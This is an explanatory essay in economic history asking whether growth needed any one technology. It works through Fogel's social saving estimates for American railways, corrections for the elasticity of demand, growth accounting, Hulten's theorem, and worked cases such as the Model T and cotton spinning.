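# How reliable are claims that growth needed one technology?

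## What does it mean to say that growth needed one technology?

Economic growth is a lasting rise in what a country produces. Historians and economists have often credited it to a few great inventions, such as the steam engine, the railway, electricity and the computer. Some have gone further and made a necessity claim, which holds that growth would have stopped, or largely failed to happen, without one particular technology. Since about 1960 economic historians have tested such claims by comparing the actual economy with a counterfactual, a description of what would have happened without the technology.

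This work began with a claim about railways by the American economist W. W. Rostow. His *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960) divided the history of every society into five stages. In the third, the "take-off", which lasts a decade or two, the old obstacles to steady growth give way, investment rises from around 5 per cent of national income to 10 per cent or more, and growth becomes the society's "normal condition". Rostow dated the American take-off to the decades before 1860 and called the railway's influence there "decisive". Mitchell's *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth* quotes his general verdict that the railway was "the most powerful single initiator of take-offs", and gives his three reasons. Railways cut transport costs and so brought new areas and products into the market, helped to create a large new export trade, and led to modern coal, iron and engineering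 industries. Rostow did not think every take-off needed railways, and he dated Britain's to the two decades after 1783, before the railway age.

Others made claims at least as strong. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), Robert Fogel quotes the transport historian Christopher Savage, who held that the settlement of the American West "would scarcely have been possible" without railways. In a review of Fogel's later book, the economic historian Lance Davis recalls debates over an "Axiom of Indispensability" and says that hardly any economic historian doubted it before 1960. "Axiom" is a fair name, because nobody had yet measured what the railways were worth.

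### The quantities involved

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. It leaves out goods used to make other goods, such as the flour in a loaf, to avoid counting them twice. Older studies often use gross national product (GNP), which counts what a country's residents earn from production at home or abroad. Both totals rise with population, so economists studying living standards use output per person, which is GDP adjusted for inflation and divided by population. In the United States, output per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). At that rate, it doubles about every 35 years.

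Output per person can rise because each worker has more machinery, or because the same workers and machinery produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, measures the second. If a mill takes on 1 per cent more workers and 1 per cent more machines and its output goes up by 3 per cent, its TFP has risen by about 2 per cent. Tim Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, points out that higher TFP and lower cost are the same thing, since both mean producing a given output with fewer resources. A railway that moves a ton of wheat with less labour, fuel and equipment than a canal boat raises TFP in transport. It also raises TFP in the whole economy, but by a much smaller proportion, because transport is only one industry.

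Economists call a technology general purpose if it keeps improving, comes into wide use and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples. These are the natural candidates for a claim that growth needed one technology, because so much else comes to depend on them. But the definition doesn't cover whether something else could have done the same job, so a technology can meet every part of it and still have a close rival.

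### Universal use does not prove importance

Fogel began by accepting the facts that had made the railways look indispensable. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways; by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats. One canal after another closed. During the 1840s, railway mileage grew by 160 per cent, pig iron output doubled and lumber output rose by 150 per cent. He argued that these facts show that railways and the economy grew together, but not how much smaller the economy would have been without railways.

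His example is a Chicago merchant who ships wheat east and clears nine cents on a bushel worth ninety. At first rail and water cost the same, all things considered, and the merchant does not care which to use. Then rail becomes two cents a bushel cheaper. Two cents is about 2 per cent of the price of the wheat, but it adds 22 per cent to the merchant's profit, so every merchant switches to rail and the canals lose all their wheat. The country gains two cents a bushel, which on all the wheat sent from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890 came to about $3.3 million. National product that year was about $12 billion, so the gain was less than 0.03 per cent.

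Whether growth needed a technology therefore depends on how much less it cost than its next best alternative, the cheapest other way of doing the same thing. We can tell from market share which of the two was cheaper, but almost nothing about how much cheaper it was. In Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013), a teacher of Fogel's work makes the same point to business students with video recorders. VHS drove out Betamax in the 1980s and made a good deal of money for its backers, but viewers would have got much the same service from Betamax.

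The argument depends on railways and canals being close substitutes. Leunig describes an extreme version by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, in which neither can have been cheaper overall if both stayed in business, so the railways saved nothing at all. That would follow only if shippers saw no difference between a train and a barge, which is too much to assume because the two differed in speed and reliability. But there is some direct evidence that railways saved less where they competed with good waterways. Albert Fishlow, who studied American railways before the Civil War, estimated that the great trunk lines accounted for only 8 per cent of the railways' total benefit, although they carried a large share of the traffic. Those lines ran where good waterways already existed, and the lines that replaced wagons were more valuable.

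### Three questions about a missing technology

"What would the economy have lost without railways?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ enormously.

The claim can mean, first, that suddenly losing the technology would have done great economic damage. Suppose that every American railway had stopped running in 1890. Farmers far from water would have had only wagons, which cost about twenty-five cents to move a ton one mile, against less than one cent by rail. Cities had grown up around their stations. Seven of the 43 main cities that received Midwestern food stood on waterways that had fallen out of use under railway competition, so even the substitutes were in poor shape. The loss would have been huge, but it would reflect how thoroughly people had arranged their lives around the railway. It would be large for almost any technology in general use, including one that was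 only two cents a bushel cheaper than its rival.

A different question is what the country would have lost if railways had never existed. People would then have maintained those waterways, dug more canals and improved the roads. As Fogel observed, some farming would also have stayed in the East and South instead of moving to the Midwest. The loss is what remains after these adaptations. Swisher's *Reassessing Railroads and Growth* defines this counterfactual as a world that lacks the technology to build railways but can still build canals.

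The loss from never having had a technology is usually smaller than the loss from suddenly switching it off, but not always. A country that loses its railways overnight keeps the wealth and know-how they helped it build, whereas a country that never had railways may lack some of that wealth and know-how too. This is why general purpose technologies are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

The remaining question is how much later the country would have reached the same prosperity if the technology had never existed. The answer expresses the loss in years, which often changes how large the loss seems.

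### From a loss of income to a delay

The conversion rests on a distinction between the level of income and its rate of growth. Suppose output per person grows by 2 per cent a year in two countries, but one is always 5 per cent poorer than the other. That gap is a level loss. The poorer country grows as fast as the richer one and reaches each level of income a fixed time later.

To find that time, write *L* for the share of income lost and *g* for the growth rate. The poorer country has (1 − *L*) of its neighbour's income. After *d* years of growth its income has multiplied by e^(*gd*), and it reaches its neighbour's starting point when (1 − *L*) × e^(*gd*) = 1. Solving for *d*:

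delay = ln(1/(1 − *L*)) / *g*

A loss of 5 per cent equals about two and a half years of growth at 2 per cent a year (−ln(0.95) / 0.02 = 0.0513 / 0.02). For small losses, dividing the loss by the growth rate is close enough.

| Share of income lost | Delay at 2% growth | Delay at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 5.3 years | 2.6 years |
| One third | 20 years | 10 years |
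| One half | 35 years | 17 years |

Fogel calculated that losing 1 per cent of national income would have held the American economy back by about three months. That implies total output growing at about 4 per cent a year. Because the population was also growing fast, income per person grew only about half as quickly, so the delay in living standards would have been about six months. In the most quoted version of the result, Davis writes that without railways Americans would have reached by 31 March 1890 the income per person they actually had on 1 January. But Fogel's three months covered only the long-distance shipment of farm produce. His upper figure for all railway freight was just under 5 per cent of national product, which at the per-person growth rate means a delay of nearer two and a half years.

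The formula holds only if growth runs at the same rate with and without the technology. If the technology would have raised the growth rate, the gap widens without limit. A country growing at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent is only about 5 per cent poorer after ten years. After fifty years it is 22 per cent poorer and needs more than sixteen further years to reach the income it would have had. Given enough time, a modest growth effect therefore outweighs a level effect that was initially much larger.

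A technology that only raises the level of income is hard to tell apart from one that raises the long-run growth rate, because it also raises growth while it spreads. Suppose a country grows by 2 per cent a year for 25 years while it builds its railways, and railways contribute 0.4 points of that. Without railways, the iron, labour and savings they used would have gone into canals and mills and contributed, say, 0.2 points. Railways therefore sped growth up by only 0.2 points, and growth did not need them, since it would otherwise have run at 1.8 per cent. After 25 years, income would be about 5 per cent lower without railways, but growth from then on would be the same. Leunig credits the distinction between contributing to growth and speeding it up to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who observed that the usual methods of growth accounting measure only the contribution and ignore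 what the resources would otherwise have done.

The long American record does not settle whether any technology changed the growth rate. Steam, electricity and computers came one after another, and average growth stayed near 2 per cent. Perhaps none of them had much effect on the rate, or perhaps each arrived in time to stop growth from slowing, in which case growth would have been slower without it.

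### What a necessity claim has to show

Fogel wrote in his 1964 book on the railways that anyone who calls them crucial is implicitly asserting that the nineteenth-century economy "lacked an effective alternative to the railroad and was incapable of producing one" (the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*, 2001, reprints the passage). People who make this claim should have to give evidence for both parts. That means comparing railways with the canals, boats and roads that people would have had by 1890 if the engineers and investors who spent sixty years improving railways had worked on those instead. Evidence that the canals of 1830 were slow and froze in winter is not enough.

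For growth to have needed the technology, the loss that remains after this comparison must be large and lasting. At 2 per cent growth a year, an income of 100 becomes about 269 in fifty years. A permanent loss of 5 per cent would have made it 256. For there to have been no growth over those fifty years, the loss would have had to reach 63 per cent. A claim of stagnation, in which growth falls to around zero and stays there, requires even more, because the loss must keep widening every year while people have every reason to look for a way round it.

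Historians have become wary of such strong claims. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey writes in her chapter *Transport or Other Domestic Reshufflings Didn’t Cause It* that no one has yet found a single material factor essential to British industrialisation. She recalls that Alexander Gerschenkron had long before urged scepticism about "essential prerequisites" of any kind. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its 1993 press release on Fogel's Nobel prize, concluded that many specific technical changes, rather than a few great innovations, determined economic development.

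That lesson is broader than Fogel's first paper could support. He wrote that he was only trying to show how thin the evidence was for the railway's decisive role, not to refute the belief in it, and that a small saving on farm freight would not prove railways unimportant. He also had to guess what improved canals would have been like in 1890, since nobody built them. People who think railways were indispensable are guessing too, usually without saying so, that no such improvement was possible.

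## How is the value of a past technology measured?

Fogel's figure for the railways came from a calculation he called the social saving. Take everything the railways carried in one year, work out what it would have cost to send it all by the next best alternative, and subtract what it actually cost. For any technology,

social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity now used

A Chicago merchant saved two cents a bushel by sending wheat by rail. Multiplying that saving by all the bushels sent gives a social saving, which economists usually express as a share of national income.

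Leunig thinks the best definition of social saving is the one Fogel gave in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979). It compares what a year's freight actually cost to move with what an identical load, sent from and to the same places, would have cost if there had been no railways. Nineteenth-century legislators had made such calculations when deciding on public aid for transport, and the Prussian statistician Ernst Engel published one for German railways in 1880, but economic historians had made little use of them before Fogel.

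Records of what a service cost to provide are rare, so historians nearly always use prices instead. Prices match costs if competition holds them down. Otherwise an estimate based on prices can be wrong, as the economic historian Peter McClelland objected in 1968. Suppose a canal company with no rivals charges ten dollars for a shipment that costs it six, and a new railway forces the price down to six. The estimate would count the four-dollar drop as a saving, but the canal's owners lose what shippers gain, so the country as a whole has saved nothing.

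A social saving can also include benefits that never appear in national income. If a train saves a holidaymaker an hour, GDP stays the same, but a historian can add the value of that hour to the total. A social saving of 5 per cent of national income then means that people gained as much as they would have from a 5 per cent rise in income, though measured income may have risen by less.

### Why the social saving is an upper bound

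The social saving multiplies the saving per unit by the quantity people buy at the new, low price. This treats them as though they would have bought just as much at the old price, which they usually wouldn't have. A passenger who pays one shilling to go to the seaside by train, and would have paid at most two, gains one shilling from the railway. If the stagecoach cost eight shillings, the social saving counts that gain as seven.

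Economists prefer to measure consumer surplus, the gain to buyers from paying less than they were willing to pay. It is one shilling for the seaside passenger and seven for someone who would otherwise have taken the coach, the same as the social saving. The two measures agree overall only if every passenger would otherwise have taken the coach, so that the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one per cent) is zero. The elasticity is close to zero for a few goods, such as Leunig's examples of plaster casts for broken bones and the smog tests that Californian law requires of drivers, but not for rail travel or cars.

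Fogel wanted to show that railways were not indispensable, so he chose a formula, the social saving, that overstates the gain to shippers. It assumes that every ton would still have moved at canal and wagon prices. If the saving was small even on that assumption, the true gain had to be smaller still. Leunig thinks the social saving suits that purpose, but that Fogel should have used consumer surplus for the broader question of how much railways affected the economy.

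An upper bound on a technology's value can be evidence against the claim that growth needed it, but not evidence for that claim. If the social saving from railways is 1 per cent of income, shippers would have lost at most that much without them. If it is 30 per cent, the true gain might still be only 10 per cent. The social saving is an upper bound only if the rest of the economy works efficiently. Later studies of the same railways dropped that assumption and reached very different results.

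### The Model T

Leunig works through a case where the innovation was a new way of making an existing product. Between 1909 and 1916, Ford cut the price of its Model T from $960 to $360, largely by building it on a moving assembly line. Because other prices rose over those years, the real fall was larger, at $786 in 1916 dollars. Ford sold 577,036 Model Ts in 1916.

$786 × 577,036 ≈ $453 million

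The value of one company's method of making one model of car was about 1 per cent of American GDP. Fogel had found roughly the same share for the railways' entire long-distance trade in farm produce in 1890.

The example appeals to Leunig because the old cost is on record, so there is no need to imagine anything like Fogel's canals. But the 1909 price is the right comparison only if Ford could have found no other savings in seven years, and figures in Leunig and Voth (2011), *Spinning Welfare*, suggest that it could have. The time Ford's workers took to assemble a chassis fell from almost twelve and a half hours in the spring of 1913 to 93 minutes a year later, but the average real price of an American car had already dropped from $2,126 in 1908 to $803 in 1913. Some of that drop came from buyers turning to cheaper models, including the Model T itself, but car makers were clearly cutting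 costs in other ways too. The "old cost" in the formula should therefore be what the old methods would have cost in 1916, after seven more years of improvement. That was probably well below the 1909 price, which would put the social saving of the assembly line itself correspondingly below 1 per cent.

### Correcting for demand

In 1916 money the old price of a Model T was $1,146, and few of the 577,036 buyers would have paid it. Fogel published a correction in 1979, and Crafts (2004) reproduces it in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*. Write φ for the old price divided by the new price, and η for the elasticity of demand. Then

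consumer surplus ÷ social saving = (φ^(1−η) − 1) / ((1 − η)(φ − 1))

The formula assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price. To derive it, we can lower the price from old to new in many tiny steps. At each step, buyers save that step's price cut times the quantity they buy at that price, and the sum of these savings is the consumer surplus. The social saving is the whole price cut times the final quantity. When we divide one by the other, the size of the market cancels out, leaving only φ and η.

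If η is 0, the ratio is 1 and the social saving needs no correction. If η is 1, the formula as written gives zero divided by zero, but as η approaches 1 its value approaches

ln φ / (φ − 1)

For the Model T, φ = 1,146 / 360 = 3.18, and the ratio is 1.158 / 2.183, or about 53 per cent. This reduces the gain from $453 million to about $240 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of GDP. If GDP grows 2 per cent a year, losing that gain would delay growth by about three months.

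The table gives the percentage of the social saving that remains after the correction.

| Old price ÷ new price | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 3.18 (Model T) | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| 5 | 62% | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 48% | 26% | 10% |

The social saving overstates the gain to consumers most when the price has fallen a long way and buyers respond strongly to price. Most inventions that people call indispensable meet both conditions. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck estimated that by 1865 railways had cut the price of passenger travel in England and Wales to an eighth of the stagecoach price, and that the price elasticity of demand was 1.3. Leunig shows that on those figures the social saving is four and a half times the consumer surplus. The overstatement is smaller if people already bought a lot at the old price, because both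 measures include the full price cut on those purchases.

Estimates for American rail freight needed a smaller correction, because canals had already made transport fairly cheap. Fogel calculated that an elasticity of 1 would reduce his own estimate of the saving on farm produce by 28 per cent, and Fishlow's estimate for all freight by 48 per cent. By the formula, those cuts correspond to alternatives that cost about 1.9 and 3.3 times as much as rail. Crafts thinks the true elasticity for freight was around 0.5, and offers a rule of thumb that the usual railway estimates are therefore about double what they should be. That correction is too large for many of them, because at an elasticity of 0.5 the formula halves the social saving only when the alternative costs nine times as much as rail. Such a large cost gap is much more plausible for countries that relied on wagons than for countries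 with good canals.

J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton urged historians in 1972 to estimate the elasticity of demand instead of setting it to zero, and Fogel came to agree. Leunig and Voth did so for all American cars between 1908 and 1923. The average real price fell by 85 per cent, from $2,126 to $317, and yearly sales rose from 64,000 to 3.6 million. The social saving, which assumes zero elasticity, comes to 14.7 per cent of GDP, although Americans were spending only 2.6 per cent of GDP on cars. Accepting 14.7 per cent as the true gain means believing that each of the 3.6 million buyers was $1,809 better off, when hardly anyone had been willing to pay the old price.

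Leunig and Voth estimated an elasticity of 1.67, which by the formula reduces the gain to 2.8 per cent of GDP. They also measured the area directly from each year's price and sales, which gave 1.8 per cent, and two other methods gave 1.2 and 3.5. A straight demand curve between the first and last years would have given 7.5 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the curve's shape. If the elasticity for the Model T was also 1.67, its gain in 1916 falls to about 37 per cent of the social saving, or about $170 million.

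### Growth accounting also credits the capital

Economists who study recent technologies more often use growth accounting, which splits measured growth into contributions from labour, different kinds of capital and total factor productivity (TFP). The method multiplies each input's growth by its share of national income. If capital earns a third of income and the capital stock grows by 3 per cent, capital contributes one percentage point of growth. TFP is the growth that labour and capital don't explain.

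Economists measure a single technology's contribution to growth by adding two items. One is the productivity gain in the industry that uses or makes it, weighted by that industry's sales as a share of GDP. The other is the contribution of the capital that embodies it, such as track and locomotives. Crafts shows that the social saving matches the weighted productivity gain but leaves out the contribution of capital.

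The reasoning is short. Higher TFP and lower cost are the same thing, so if competition holds prices down to cost, and wages and the cost of capital stay the same, φ is also the ratio of new productivity to old. Dividing the social saving by GDP gives

social saving / GDP = (φ − 1) × (industry's sales / GDP)

which is the percentage rise in the industry's TFP times its share of GDP. Ford's sales of Model Ts in 1916 came to $208 million, a little under half of 1 per cent of GDP. On these assumptions TFP in making them had risen by 218 per cent, and the product is the same 1 per cent of GDP as before. Spread over seven years, that is about 0.14 percentage points of growth a year.

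Leaving out the capital makes sense if the savings that paid for it could have earned as much elsewhere. Imagine a country that invests 100 in railways. The railways' owners earn 8 a year, and shippers save 10 a year in freight. In growth accounting, the railways' contribution is 18. Without railways, the owners would have put their 100 into canals, mills or houses. If they had earned 8 there too, the country would have been only 10 a year poorer, which is the social saving. The 18 measures only what the railways contributed, so it is the wrong figure to use for a claim that growth needed railways.

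The social saving can also slightly understate the gain. Each further canal or mill would probably have earned less than the one before, so the owners might have got 6 instead of 8, and the country would have been 12 poorer. This matters more when the alternatives are poor and the investment is large. Any profit above the normal return also counts as part of the gain, though British railways seem to have made little. Crafts cites the economic historian Gary Hawke's estimates that railway investment in Britain earned about 5 per cent for the investors and 15 per cent for society as a whole. Because of competition, including from coastal ships, most of the benefit went to the people who used the trains.

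### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by that gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. Under these conditions, a small improvement in rail freight can be valued using freight rates and tonnage, without working out how it changes where people live, what farmers grow or how large factories become. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, gives the example of oil, whose sales are normally around 2 per cent of GDP. If oil producers become 1 per cent less efficient, total output falls by 0.02 per cent.

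The theorem uses the industry's sales, not just the value it adds, because a productivity gain increases the output from everything the industry uses, including what it buys from others. A mill that gets 1 per cent more flour from the same grain, labour and machinery gains output worth 1 per cent of its total sales, even though grain accounts for most of the price of flour. Because sales include inputs bought from other industries, the sales of all industries add up to more than GDP.

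The calculation can leave out the rest of the economy because, in an efficient economy, people already use each input where it is worth most. An extra hour of labour is then worth the same on a farm as in a factory. If cheap transport draws a few workers from farms to factories, the output gained in factories roughly equals the output lost on farms. Donaldson (2025), in *Transport Infrastructure and Policy Evaluation*, applies this reasoning to a new subway line that cuts some commuters' travelling time by 10 per cent. The national gain is 10 per cent of the value of the time they spent travelling, expressed as a share of national income. Wages and house prices may rise near the line, but adding those increases to the total would count the same gain twice.

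Fogel multiplied the same two things, a productivity gain and a share of national income, fourteen years before Hulten's proof. *Evaluating Transportation Improvements Quantitatively* (Allen, Fuchs and Wong, 2025) tests how closely the two approaches match, using a model in which people move house, change routes and trade with different places whenever a road or railway improves. The social saving still exactly equals the gain from a small improvement, as long as there is no congestion and people do not make one another more or less productive by living close together. Under those conditions, Fogel's assumption that goods kept moving in the same pattern causes no error.

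Railways were a large improvement, so to value them we have to add up the gains from many small ones, using the industry's share of GDP at each step. The demand correction does the same thing. With an elasticity of 1, buyers spend the same total whatever the price, so the share stays constant and the gain is the share times ln φ. For the Model T, that is 0.46 per cent times 1.16, or 0.53 per cent of GDP, which matches the corrected figure.

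When the elasticity is not 1, the good's share of spending changes as the technology improves. Donaldson shows that for a moderately large improvement, we only need to know how much the share changes. In effect, we multiply the logarithm of the productivity gain by the average of the shares before and after. If the elasticity is well below 1, the share was much larger when the good was expensive, so today's share can badly understate the loss from doing without something like electricity. It is hard to isolate the change that the technology itself caused. Fogel credited the railways with all the growth in freight since before they were built, though population and industry were also growing for other reasons.

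### Gains that these methods miss

Both methods treat a technology as a cheaper way of doing the same thing. That works for cotton yarn, but much less well for goods that people could not buy before at any price. Crafts points out that rail passengers often paid more than the fare on the alternative because they wanted the speed. A comparison of fares alone would count the railway as a loss to them. Historians can account for this by valuing the hours saved, but a wholly new service has no earlier version to compare it with.

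The economist Jerry Hausman suggested a shortcut for estimating what a service is worth to its users beyond what they pay, which is to divide half its yearly sales by the elasticity of demand. For a service with sales of $2 billion and an elasticity of 2, this gives a gain of $500 million a year. Hausman estimated the gain from voice messaging in the United States at $1.27 billion a year. Growth accounting misses gains like this because its price indices track the cost of buying existing goods, not the cost of staying equally well off.

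The social saving also leaves out gains in industries whose costs per unit fall as they grow. If cheap transport lets a factory sell to the whole country, its goods become cheaper to make as well as to ship, but that measure includes only the cheaper shipping. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1969 that such benefits could be ten times the social saving, although he named no industry where this had happened. Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears as an example. Its 1897 catalogue had 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products, and the company depended on fast, reliable delivery that canals could not match.

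Estimates made for British transport policy in the late 1990s are more modest. Crafts reports that market power in the industries that use transport raises the benefit by about 10 per cent, and that the benefit rises by up to 50 per cent in simulations that include the gains from firms clustering together. Britain already had good roads and railways by then, so a country getting its first railways might gain more. Some apparent extra benefits are already counted in the social saving. For example, it fully covers the benefit of bringing remote land into cultivation, because that benefit reaches farmers only through cheaper freight.

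The social saving also leaves out spillovers, the benefits that reach people who neither make a technology nor pay for it. When electricity replaced steam, factory owners found they could redesign the whole building, and others could copy the design. The social saving of electric power would not include this gain. Growth accounting would include it, but as higher productivity in manufacturing, without linking it to electricity. New goods, scale economies and spillovers all make the true gain larger than the measured one, so the social saving is an upper bound only on what users save by doing the same things more cheaply. A small social saving is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a technology was necessary for shipping grain, but weaker evidence against such a claim when the technology's main effect was to make new things possible.

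A technology is worth less to the country that uses it when some of the gains go to foreign buyers. Cotton accounted for almost a quarter of the contribution of total factor productivity to British growth between 1780 and 1860. But Britain typically exported about half of its cotton goods, and their price relative to other goods fell from 6.3 in 1770 to 1.0 in 1841. Mainly because of this fall, a given quantity of British exports bought about 45 per cent fewer imports in 1851 than in 1801. Much of the benefit of the spinning machines therefore went to people abroad who bought cheap cloth. Crafts cites the economic historian Knick Harley, who valued the growth of the industry at 25 per cent of British income in 1841 when he ignored the falling export prices, and at a little over 11 per cent when he allowed for them.

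The size of these figures is in doubt. Leunig and Voth found that Harley had measured the wrong area under the demand curve, and in the two calculations they checked, the gain fell from 17.6 to 13.8 per cent and from 8.7 to 2.9 per cent. There is still a gap between the national gain and the total gain, and it also appears in modern data. In the late 1990s Ireland produced information technology worth 14 per cent of its GDP, but its purchases were worth only 1.4 per cent. Growth accounting puts the technology's contribution to Irish growth at 3.8 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2000. The social saving, which measures the gain to Irish buyers, was about 0.4 points a year for 1992 to 1999.

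Leunig and Voth recalculated the social saving from cotton spinning for 1784 to 1820, when the cost of turning raw cotton into yarn fell by almost nine-tenths. They put it at 17.6 per cent of GDP for all the yarn spun in Britain and 7.5 per cent for the yarn that stayed in the country. Correcting for demand reduces the gain to about 6 per cent in total and 2.6 per cent for British buyers. The 2.6 per cent is the starting point for any argument that Britain's own growth needed the spinning machines.

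## Were railways indispensable to American growth?

By 1890 the north-eastern United States no longer grew enough food for its people. New England, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania grew only 36 per cent of the wheat they ate, while twelve Midwestern states grew 71 per cent of the country's grain. Trains carried most of the grain that moved between the regions, and Fogel first tested the railways' importance on this trade. Leunig remarks that nobody thought it was the railways' most important work, but it was simple to measure. Fogel counted only wheat, corn, beef and pork, which made up about nine-tenths of the farm goods sent from the Midwest to the East and South.

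### Wagons or boats

If wagons had been the only alternative, railways would have looked indispensable. In 1890 about 12.7 million tons of wheat and corn travelled roughly 900 miles each between regions, and wagons cost about 25 cents more than trains to move a ton one mile:

12.7 million × 900 × $0.25 ≈ $2.86 billion

Adding livestock and road maintenance brought the saving to about $4 billion, more than a third of national product. Fogel thought losing that much would have set the economy back two decades.

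The raw saving was also 43 per cent more than American farming earned in a year, so it can't be what the country would really have lost. A ton of corn sold for about $13 in Chicago, and carting it 900 miles would have cost about $225, so nobody would have sent it. Wagons cost nearly 60 times as much per ton-mile as grain shippers were paying, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the demand correction removes more than three-quarters of the saving, leaving about 8 per cent of national income. The formula is not reliable over so large a price change, so this is only a rough estimate of the true loss.

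Boats were the realistic alternative to railways. Every large Midwestern market was on navigable water, as were all but four of the 43 main cities that bought Midwestern food, counting waterways that had fallen out of use. Shipping wheat from Chicago to New York cost 0.139 cents per ton-mile by water and 0.523 cents by rail. In a random sample of thirty routes, the average distance was 1,574 miles by water and 926 by rail. Even so, counting only freight charges, the country would have saved $38 million a year by shipping everything by boat.

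Shippers used trains anyway because boats had other costs, and Fogel's main contribution was to put a price on each of them.

| Cost of using water instead of rail, 1890 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost or damaged | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Extra stocks, because boats were slow and canals froze | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
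| Public money spent on waterways | 18 |
| Total | 70 |

The largest item in Fogel's estimate covered the standard objection to canals, that they were slow and closed for about five months of the year. A merchant in Boston could get round both problems by stocking up in the autumn. Fogel assumed that boats took a month longer than trains, so merchants would have needed stocks to cover that month and the five frozen ones, or half a year's shipments. Those stocks would have been worth $297 million. Holding them would have cost $18 million a year in interest, at 6 per cent, and another $30 million in storage. This overstates the railways' advantage, because a harvest has to be stored through the winter with or without trains.

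The total saving of $70 million was 0.6 per cent of national product, which Fogel rounded up to "about 1 per cent". Even if the railways had carried everything free, the saving would have been only 1.3 per cent.

Some of Fogel's inputs were guesses. He meant to use linear programming, a mathematical method for choosing the lowest-cost combination, to find the cheapest routes with and without trains, but Davis points out that he never solved the problem. He also applied one wheat rate to all grain and one pork rate to all meat. Still, his conclusion would hold even with a large error. He estimated that the trade cost about $88 million as actually shipped and would have cost about $157 million by water, including extra costs. If the true cost by water had been double his estimate, railways would still have saved less than 2 per cent of national product.

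### Farms far from water

Farmers had to get their wheat to Chicago before it could be shipped onward. On these shorter trips the train often replaced a wagon, so the saving was larger. In his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel made two estimates of this saving, which he called alpha and beta.

Alpha measures what railways saved compared with sending the same crops from the same farms to the same markets by wagon to the nearest water and then by boat. Fogel estimated this saving at 2.8 per cent of national product, using a sample of counties in the North Atlantic states. Leunig notes that wagons account for 85 per cent of the alpha saving, though most of the miles in Fogel's hypothetical journeys were by water. Alpha therefore has the same fault as the $4 billion figure. For a farm far from any river, it may include a wagon bill several times the value of the crop,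 although the railway can't have been worth more to that land than the crop itself.

For his beta estimate, Fogel assumed that without railways nobody would have farmed land more than 40 miles from navigable water, so the country would have lost the rent on that land but not paid to cart crops from it. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2013), which shares its title with Fogel's book, sets out how his figures add up. The abandoned land would have earned about $154 million a year. Farmers within 40 miles of water would have kept going, at an extra haulage cost of at most $94 million. Together that is $248 million, or 2.1 per cent of national product. Adding the long-distance saving, which Fogel's book put at $73 million, gives $321 million, or 2.7 per cent.

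Donaldson and Hornbeck repeated the land calculation with digital maps and got $181 million instead of $154 million. They also found that farmland more than 40 miles from both water and rail earned only about $4 million in 1890, so 40 miles seems a fair guess at how far a farmer could afford to cart a crop. They caution that a loss of 2.7 per cent of national product sounds small but is half of what all American farmland earned, which was only $642 million a year, or 5.35 per cent of national product.

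Without railways, people would also have dug more canals. Three-quarters of the lost land value was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas, so Fogel used detailed maps to plan 37 new canals totalling 5,000 miles. They would have brought most of the abandoned land, by value, within 40 miles of water and removed about 30 per cent of the local loss. Paul David calculated that the canals would have earned the country more than 50 per cent a year on their cost. At that return, somebody would surely have built them, unless Fogel had underestimated their cost. Fogel also assumed that, without railways, people would have improved more roads.

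The table gives the saving on farm freight as a percentage of national product.

| What replaces the railways | Long-distance | Local | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing waterways, same shipments (alpha) | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Existing waterways, remote land abandoned (beta) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| New canals and better roads, alpha | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| New canals and better roads, beta | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

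Fogel scaled up his farm estimate to cover coal, timber, manufactures and other goods, and arrived at 4.7 per cent of national product for all railway freight. Leunig calls this step crude and describes the result as an alpha estimate, while Herranz-Loncán, in *Railroad Impact in Backward Economies*, notes that it allows for better canals and roads. Both descriptions fit if Fogel started from the 1.8 per cent in the third row. In that case, the 4.7 per cent already assumes 5,000 miles of canals that were never built. Scaling up the 3.4 per cent in the first row by the same proportion would give about 9 per cent. This is only a rough check, because new canals in Iowa would have done little to help move Pennsylvania coal.

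The 4.7 per cent figure excludes the gain to passengers, which Boyd and Walton put at 2.6 per cent of national product in 1890, including the value of time saved. Together the two come to 7.3 per cent, or a little under four years of growth at 2 per cent a year.

### Fishlow's higher figure

Fishlow used the same method and got 3.7 per cent for freight in 1859, when the network was much smaller. The railways' average freight rate then fell from 2.58 cents per ton-mile in 1859 to less than one cent in 1890, and they carried far more. Crafts reports that extending Fishlow's estimate to 1890 using the railways' productivity growth would give a much higher figure than Fogel's. In 2000, Fishlow still maintained that the true figure was at least 10 per cent.

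Fogel's and Fishlow's estimates differ by about $600 million, roughly half the railways' value on Fishlow's count. Leunig concludes that no single estimate of this kind is authoritative, since two such careful historians could come no closer. The main disagreement seems to be over what the railways replaced. Fogel assumed that, without railways, Americans would have improved their canals and roads in the decades before 1890. An estimate extrapolated from 1859 using the railways' productivity growth includes their later improvements but assumes that boats and wagons did not improve.

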